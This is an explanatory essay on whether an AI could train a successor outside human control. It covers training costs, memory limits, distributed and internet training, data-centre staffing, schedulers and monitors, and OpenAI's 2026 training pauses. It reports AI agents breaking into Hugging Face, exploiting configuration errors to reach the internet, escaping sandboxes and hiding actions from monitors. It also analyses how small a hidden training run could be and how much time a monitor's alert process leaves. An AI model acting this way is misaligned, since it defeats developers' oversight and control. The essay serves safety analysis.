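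The right measure of cost depends on who wants to train. A new company that wants its own cluster has to pay the purchase price. A group that needs the chips for only a few months can pay the rental price, if anyone has that many to rent. A company that already has the cluster pays for electricity and gives up the other work the chips could have done. The same is true when a model would retrain itself on its developer's machines. The run would not require $4 billion or even $950 million, but it would take chips away from other work.

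### How the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues applied their depreciation method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They found that the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Using rental or purchase prices instead, they found growth by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the choice of measure affects the cost of a single model much more than the trend.

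Cottier and colleagues think their individual cost estimates for models trained on GPUs are generally accurate within a factor of three or four. They checked their methods against OPT-175B, a Meta model whose developers published a logbook. At the logbook's rate of $2,500 an hour, the run cost $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the depreciation method gave $700,000, which suggests that the depreciation method may underestimate costs in some cases.

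Extending the trend from GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run for a publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The trend line reaches roughly $300 million by the middle of 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. The $540 million in the worked example is higher, but it doesn't contradict the trend, given the margin of error and the assumed price of the hardware. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected costs to rise faster, and said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent only about $500 million in total on the final training runs for the models it developed in 2024, including GPT-4.5.

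Company accounts now give a better view of total spending, but not of the cost of single runs. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that spending went on running models for customers. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports $8.95 billion of spending and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The filing does not separate training costs from research costs.

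### The experiments before the final run

Before a final run, developers use compute to test ideas on smaller models, generate training data with existing models, and train some models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, they took the totals from documents the companies published when they went public in January 2026, and estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used to train each released model.

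| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs, and Denain and Wu could only place its cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall to about 12% of MiniMax's total, although that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so the true share for its final runs may be lower than 12.3%. Final runs would still be a minority of each company's total under any plausible correction.

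These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or wait to start the next job.

Cottier and colleagues had earlier estimated a much smaller gap. They thought that the compute for a model's whole development was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, so the final run would take a little under half. They had a few cases to go on:

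- OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- BLOOM's developers spent about 63% of their compute on smaller models.
- The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 14% of what the main model took, and this leaves out failures and other experiments.

OpenAI's figure for 2024 implies a ratio of about ten. Cottier and colleagues counted the work leading to one model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's R&D compute, including basic research that may only help later models. Companies may also have started to experiment more. The available figures do not show how much of the difference between the two estimates each of these explains.

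### Repeating a known recipe

The experiments are expensive because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. A model that only repeated a known recipe, using its developer's code, data and settings, would not need them. The remaining cost would be the final run and perhaps a few tests and failed starts. In 2024, final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up between 29% and 49% of the development cost of four leading models. A model that did this work itself would replace their pay with the cost of its own inference, but it would still need the same chips for training.

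An outsider would have a less complete recipe, but Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that companies can train on the output of a stronger competitor's model. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If followers can avoid much of the experimentation, final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

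The trouble with an exact repetition is that it produces a model about as good as the original. This would count as successor training if the new model were meant as a replacement, but it would not be the large gain that premise 2 is about. One way to get a better model from the same recipe is to use more compute, so a run ten times as large would cost about ten times as much. The other way is to improve the recipe, which brings back the experiments. (Methods also improve over time and make a given capability cheaper, so the same final run buys more in later years.)

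However, at any moment a leading developer has probably tested improvements that it has not yet used in a full run. A model with access to those results could train a substantially better successor for the price of the final run alone, because the developer would already have paid for the research.

Even then, premise 2 holds for anyone who has to buy or rent the compute, since few people or organisations can spend a billion dollars on one run. But a leading company could do the same run with a small share of the computing power it already has. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. The 347 million chip-hours in the worked example would take up 6% of that for 145 days, or all of it for less than nine days.

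## Why training needs specialised hardware

Premise 3 is that the compute for a large training run is expensive and runs on specialised hardware that people manage. All the cost estimates above are based on accelerator hours. If ordinary computers could do the same work, a model with access to enough of them would not need a data centre.

Personal computers are poorly suited to training large models because each machine has too little memory for the model and too slow a connection to the others. Raw speed is not the obstacle. A good desktop processor performs about 10^12 FLOP per second, so a thousand of them match the peak speed of one H100, and a hundred million match a cluster of 100,000 H100s. People own more than a billion personal computers.

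### Memory

During training, the hardware has to store much more than the model. Most developers train in mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers while keeping a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. They need this copy because a single step often changes a weight by too little for a 16-bit number to record. Training also requires an optimiser, the method that uses gradients to update the weights. A gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects the error. Adam, a common optimiser, stores two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares.

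Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the memory this takes:

| What the hardware stores | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradients at 16 bits | 2 |
| Exact copy of the weights at 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, takes 3 gigabytes to store at 2 bytes per weight, but at least 24 gigabytes to train at 16 bytes per weight. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure. Some optimisers need less memory because they store coarser averages of past gradients, but Rajbhandari and colleagues warn that this may affect how reliably training works.

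At 16 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes of memory, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training must also store activations, the intermediate results that the network computes for each input and needs again when training works backwards. For GPT-2, activations take about 60 gigabytes when the program trains on 32 texts of a thousand tokens at once, which is more than everything in the table combined. The program can discard most of them and recalculate them later, which reduces the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but adds about a third more computation.

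Running the same model takes far less memory than training it. Operators can usually round the weights to 8 bits with little harm to performance, so a trillion weights fit into 1 terabyte, or 13 chips, plus some memory for the text the model is working on. Two servers with eight chips each could run the model, but training all its weights would take at least 25 such servers. A model may therefore be able to run on hardware that is too small for anyone, including the model itself, to train it.

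The memory gap between running and training is much smaller for an adapter, because the original weights stay fixed and need no gradients, higher-precision copy or running averages. A trillion fixed weights at 16 bits take 2 terabytes, or 25 chips, and the adapter adds little. Hardware that can run a model is therefore nearly enough to train an adapter for it, although activations still need memory.

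Memory limits also depend on how long someone is willing to wait. A program can move part of the data to a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful, and fetch it when needed, but Rajbhandari and colleagues report that the transfers can take up to half of the training time. They also worked out how to divide the 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-weight model among 1,024 GPUs, at 16 gigabytes each, but thought the training could take more than a year on 2019 chips.

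Memory speed matters too. To generate each token, the hardware has to read every weight of a dense model from memory. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and an H100 can read more than 3 terabytes per second from it. A typical desktop reads less than a tenth of a terabyte per second. Even if it had room for a trillion 8-bit weights, it would need over ten seconds per token, while 13 H100s, each reading its own share, would need about a fortieth of a second.

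### How a cluster divides the work

If 200 chips can hold one copy of a model, a cluster of 100,000 chips can hold up to 500 copies. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main ways to divide the work within and between copies:

- **Data parallelism** gives each copy different training data. After every step, the copies average their gradients and make the same change, so they stay identical.
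- **Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers on different chips, which pass activations along like workers on an assembly line.
- **Tensor parallelism** divides the matrices inside a layer, so the chips have to combine their results in every layer.
- **Expert parallelism** puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

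Large training runs combine several ways of splitting work across chips. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs using data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, plus a fourth method that divides long texts. Chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server but only tens between servers, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism, which needs the most communication, within one server.

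The gradients for a trillion-weight model take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, which is fast for a home connection, and 40 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, which is typical between servers in a cluster. Averaging the gradients across copies of the model takes about twice as long as sending them, because each copy must send its gradients and then receive the result. For *N* copies, the usual method moves *2 · (N − 1)/N* times the size of the gradients through each connection.

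Even 40 seconds per step would be far too long, so a cluster uses many connections at once. If 200 chips share a copy of the model, each sends only the gradients for its own part, about 10 gigabytes. That takes 0.2 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, and the chips can send some of the gradients while they are still calculating.

Home internet connections would make training a large model impractically slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights that needed about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging 32-bit gradients would take about eight days per update, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

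The machines in ordinary training have to wait for one another, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. Avraham and colleagues note that the Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy with spare machines because it controlled the whole cluster, whereas volunteers who lend their computers to a training run can switch them off whenever they like.

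### Training with fewer exchanges

The 5,000 years assume that the machines exchange gradients after every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, found that they can do it far less often. DiLoCo works as follows:

1. Each worker, which may be a whole group of chips in one place, receives the same starting weights and its own part of the data.
2. It trains its copy alone for many steps, typically 500, with a variant of Adam.
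3. It subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to find the total change.
4. The workers exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the shared starting weights. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which worked better than applying the plain average.
6. Every worker receives the new shared weights, and the next round begins.

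With *k* workers, the average in step 4 is *Δ = (1/k) · Σ(θ − θᵢ)*, where *θ* is the starting weights and *θᵢ* is worker *i*'s weights after its local steps. The copies drift apart during a round, but if they don't drift too far, the average of their changes is still a useful direction for the update.

Exchanging changes once every 500 steps, rather than at every step, cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. For the trillion-weight model, a 4.4-hour transfer at 1 gigabit per second then averages 32 seconds per step, which is less time than a 400-gigabit-per-second connection needs to send the full gradients at every step. Later versions also compress the changes, or send them in pieces while training continues.

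Douillard and colleagues tested the method mainly on a model with 150 million weights. They scored it by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Eight DiLoCo workers reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and compute. When the workers exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%. Their largest model had just 400 million weights, though, and later research has found that adding workers makes training less efficient. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute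 as a centralised run to reach the same result. Nobody has tested this with anything like 10,000 workers.

DiLoCo reduces the communication between workers, but each worker still has to hold a full copy of the model in memory and train it. For a trillion-weight model, each worker would need about 200 chips with fast connections among them. The method makes it possible to replace one huge data centre with several smaller ones, but it does not by itself let home computers take part.

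Large companies are interested in training a single model across distant data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a ten-gigawatt training run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

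*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training that a company splits among its own sites from training in which a community pools its machines over the internet. The distinction matters for premise 3. The company no longer needs one enormous building, but it still uses accelerators in data centres that it controls. Only community training could show that a large run is possible without such accelerators.

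### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models on pooled machines. The table lists the main public runs. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the 6 · *N* · *D* rule, so they are approximate.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Invited participants with up to 112 H100s |
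| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Invited participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at a time, mostly with consumer or workstation GPUs, plus the operator's own |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and a program tested each participant's contribution before including it. At least 70 participants joined over the whole run. Each trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then compressed its changes by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor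 of 146, and each participant's update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each machine saved the changes it left out and added most of their value to the next round.

As a result, the machines trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were training 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was about 82%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as many tokens and released in 2023, scored 65.6%.

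The slow connections therefore did little harm, but the participants used specialised hardware. The run joined about 20 expensive servers in different places, using Nvidia's B200, a data-centre accelerator newer than the H100. At 16 bytes per weight, training a model with 72 billion weights takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory, nearly fifty times as much as a gaming card with 24 gigabytes has. INTELLECT-1 similarly joined up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s.

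Pluralis-8B is a counterexample to the claim that training needs specialised hardware. Avraham and colleagues restricted outside participants to consumer and workstation GPUs, plus one data-centre card, the L40S, that is equivalent to a workstation card. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, and 55% of them had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, which people normally buy for games. The system used pipeline parallelism, dividing the model's layers into seven stages, so no participant had to hold the whole model.

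Pipelines are normally far too slow over home connections. In this model, the activations for one text of 4,096 tokens come to 671 megabits, which take over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second, while a stage finishes its calculations in about a quarter of a second. Avraham and colleagues solved this by designing the layers so that machines could send one hundredth of the numbers and reconstruct the rest. Machines holding copies of the same stage also averaged only 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background. With these changes, a machine typically spent about half as long communicating as calculating.

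The system produced 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a cluster of H100s training a comparable model. Its training error stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference run used the same compression, so the comparison measures only the harm from unreliable machines and connections. Avraham and colleagues tested the compression separately in smaller models and found that it did not slow learning.

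The volunteers' computing power was less impressive. All the GPUs in the run, including the operator's, had a combined peak speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, roughly that of 40 H100s. About 30% of this was in the first and last stages, which ran only on the operator's machines. The operator also kept four machines in each of the other five stages.

The system admitted about 60 outside machines at a time and turned away most requests because it was full, so a shortage of volunteers did not keep the run small. Adding machines to earlier stages would not have made the pipeline faster, because it runs only as fast as its slowest stage, which was the last one. Avraham and colleagues chose not to add machines there because more copies would have drifted further apart and slowed learning.

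Machines training a larger model would spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data, because doubling a layer's width doubles the activations passed between machines but roughly quadruples the calculations. However, a single copy of a trillion-weight model would need about 670 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for activations, and a training run would need many copies to finish in a reasonable time.

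Parameter counts can make training runs over the internet look closer to those of the leading models than they are. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, and so beat Covenant-72B. But training compute also depends on the number of tokens, so the larger model did not necessarily use more compute.

Covenant-72B took about one and a half times as many FLOP to train as GPT-3 did in 2020. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B, and newer models may have taken more. Jack Clark compares the number of chips in *ImportAI 449*, his newsletter on AI research, giving perhaps 160 for Covenant-72B and tens or hundreds of thousands for a leading model. A single donor can provide more compute than the internet projects have pooled so far. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training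 run launched* (2026) announces an open run on GPU time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. With 23 billion active weights and 18 trillion tokens, the run would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP if it finishes as planned, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

The gap between internet training and leading models could narrow. Epoch AI found that since 2020 compute had grown by about a factor of 20 a year for internet training, compared with 5 for leading models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will. It thinks that compression and less frequent exchanges could reduce bandwidth needs enough for much larger internet runs, but that the organisers are unlikely to collect enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached 2.43 × 10^18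 FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days at that speed, it could have done a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a twenty-fourth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin gives a more generous comparison, since its miners own about $30 billion of equipment. Their machines cannot train neural networks, but the same money would buy enough accelerators for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. The machines that generate the model's attempts at tasks need less memory than those doing the training, don't have to exchange gradients, and can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, learned from attempts generated by a distributed network that used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training. Since post-training now rivals pretraining in compute, a growing share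 of the work could move outside the main cluster. Most home computers would still be unsuitable, because each machine or small group of machines has to hold the whole model and keep downloading new versions. Downloading a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes more than two hours at 1 gigabit per second.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips in a cluster also starts to limit training runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

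### Who makes the hardware

Few companies can make advanced accelerators, which matters if the difficulty lies in collecting enough of them. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that AI developers use, and Google and Amazon design their own, but TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of these companies' advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced between one and two million H100s in 2024. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. New orders for these machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, so TSMC cannot raise output quickly.

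SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging then joins the memory stacks to the processor, so closely that thousands of connections can run between them. TSMC does much of this packaging. A shortage of either memory or packaging can delay accelerator production even when there are plenty of processors.

This makes it very hard for anyone to build a large supply of accelerators independently, but does less to restrict the use of those already installed. By Epoch AI's count in December 2025, the chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon had the computing power of about 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, less than 2% of the total.

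## Dependence on the people who run the data centres

A model that works for its developer already runs on some of these accelerators, writes code for them and may start jobs on them. It still depends on people to supply power and cooling and to replace broken equipment. It also needs their permission, which they give through accounts, computing budgets, a place in the queue for chips and approval for large runs.

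Both kinds of dependence fit premise 3, which is only that people manage the hardware. Physical dependence does little to support premise 4, which is that a model cannot obtain or direct compute without those people. A technician who replaces a failed GPU keeps the cluster running for every job on it, including any that nobody approved.

### Failures and repairs

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 attributes about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions during training to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. These faults interrupted the run about six times a day on 16,384 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused nearly 60% of all the unexpected interruptions. At the same overall rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would have an unexpected interruption about every half hour.

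Software dealt with most of these. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Automated recovery generally works like this:

1. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the optimiser's averages.
2. A monitoring program notices that a chip has reported an error or that the job has stalled.
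3. The cluster's software removes the faulty server from the job and puts a spare one in its place.
4. All the machines load the last checkpoint and continue from there.

A failure therefore loses the work done since the last checkpoint, and restarting takes further time. Saving more often reduces the lost work, but each save also takes time. If a save takes time *s* and the average time between failures is *M*, a standard approximation for the best interval between saves is *√(2sM)*. With one-minute saves and the Llama 3 run's three hours between interruptions, the best interval is about 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up about 10% of the run. With an interruption every half hour, they would take up about 26%, though ten-second saves would bring this back to 10%. Larger clusters therefore make recovery harder, but much of the difficulty is a software problem that a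 capable model could help to solve.

### If the staff left

If everyone who works at a data centre like Meta's left during a training run, while the electricity grid and the outside network kept working, the servers would fail slowly. The cluster has 2,048 servers. If each of the six daily hardware faults permanently disabled a server with eight GPUs, the cluster would lose about 0.3% of its remaining servers each day, leaving *2,048 · e^(−0.003t)* after *t* days. This is pessimistic, because a restart fixes many faults. Even so, about 85% of the servers would still work after 54 days, and half after nearly eight months. At the same failure rate, the Grok 4-sized run in the cost estimates would take about 190 days instead of 145, provided that the training software could carry on with fewer machines.

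In a data centre without staff, the cooling and power systems that all the servers share would probably fail first. Chips running at full power overheat and shut down within minutes if the coolant stops flowing. Data centres have spare pumps and chillers, so one breakdown usually does no harm, but the next one may if nobody has repaired the first. In a power cut, batteries typically last for the few minutes that diesel generators need to start, and the generators often run out of fuel within a day or two. An empty data centre might therefore stop in the first bad storm or keep going for months. A run of a few weeks would have a fair chance of finishing, but a cluster left untouched for several years would almost certainly stop working.

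Robots could extend this time. Swapping a server in a standard rack is repetitive, and a robot that could do it would deal with the most frequent faults. A leaking pipe or a damaged transformer is harder to repair because each case is different. Somebody would also have to make and deliver the spare parts, so an AI would need control of factories as well as data centres to do without people indefinitely.

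Physical dependence on data centre staff seriously limits a single training run mainly when the staff use it deliberately. They can cut the power within minutes, which is much more effective than walking out. But cutting the power also stops every other job in the building, and the staff would first have to know that something was wrong.

### How a job gets its chips

In a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler decides which jobs run. A request typically specifies an account, a number of chips and a length of time. The scheduler checks the request against the account's budget, puts it in a queue and starts the job when enough chips are free. People set the budgets and priorities, but nobody has to look at each request. An AI agent with its own account could therefore start a training job within its budget without asking anyone.

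An agent could hide a small training run more easily than a large one. Training a small adapter may take one chip less than an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP, about twice as large as Covenant-72B's, would take roughly 690,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed in the cost estimates, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. Those chips would be about 0.06% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI, and renting them at $2.74 per chip-hour would cost about $1.9 million. Someone might still notice, because chips are scarce and other teams want them. A run the size of Grok 4's would be much harder to hide, because it would take 6% of OpenAI's computing power for nearly five months.

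Developers also check what agents do once they have access, and software does nearly all of the checking. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's published figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before the agent could carry it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system checked finished work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of those.

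People at Anthropic mostly decide in advance what agents may do, and software applies those decisions a billion times a month. The number of blocked actions does not measure how many harmful ones the monitor missed.

### AI's share of the research

The more research an AI does, the more reasons its developer has to give it an account, a budget and permission to launch experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI R&D Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work that AI does entirely alone. Mint explains the top three levels:

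| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct the work closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general instruction | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Anthropic rated 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work measured.

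The method leaves room for error. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. Because both models are from the same family, they may make the same mistakes about what counts as leading a task. The index also does not measure authority over compute. An agent can lead the work on an experiment from start to finish even if a person chose the experiment and set its budget.

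METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But human researchers remained in control, and the speed-up came largely from their use of AI as an assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon."

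Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Those answers came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and are hard to reconcile with a doubling in the pace of progress. People may overestimate the help they get, or their own work may not have been what limited progress.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder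 to check, and repeated METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

That may change soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months makes such forecasts hard to dismiss, but it was from AL3 to AL4, where a person still supervises. No work is at AL5, so there is no trend to extrapolate for the last step.

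### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has shown that a developer can still stop its own training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reports that OpenAI first stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

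By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, having determined on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level its safety rules call "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI published that update on 1 September.

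Later the same month, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. This time OpenAI blocked internet access.

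| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | The Hugging Face break-in | Gradually, as each type of work met new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and concern about new models' abilities | 28 August |
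| Reinforcement learning and internal use of the leading models | A research model's access to the internet in September | 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the August measures did not pause all research, training or products. But they did stop some of the company's most important work, and OpenAI said that the security changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." OpenAI could take these measures only because it was still able to refuse a run.

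The pauses are weaker evidence about training that nobody approved. OpenAI knew about the runs it stopped, and nothing in its accounts suggests that a model tried to keep them going. Both the July break-in and the September incident began with software exceeding its permissions, and people restricted it afterwards. The Tribune reports that in tests before the October restart, agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

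In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a more worrying flaw. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An agent that could hide its actions could also hide the launch of a training job, at least until someone noticed that the chips were unavailable for other work.

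Even a working monitor leaves an agent some time to act. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. An hour is far too short for a large training run but long enough to train a small adapter.

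Models differ in how far they respect limits. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal of an action. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran both tests itself, and Astra's good behaviour does not make the barriers stronger. Another research model exploited a configuration error later that month.

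### Whether developers would give up the decision

People could also lose control of compute without a break-in, because their employers may want them to give it up. Transformer argues that the first company to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage, so companies have strong incentives to take people out of the loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of building an automated AI researcher, and The Indian Express gives the target date as March 2028. If OpenAI succeeds, it will presumably give the system chips to run experiments. Needing permission to use compute would then do little to restrain the model, because the company would want it to have that compute.

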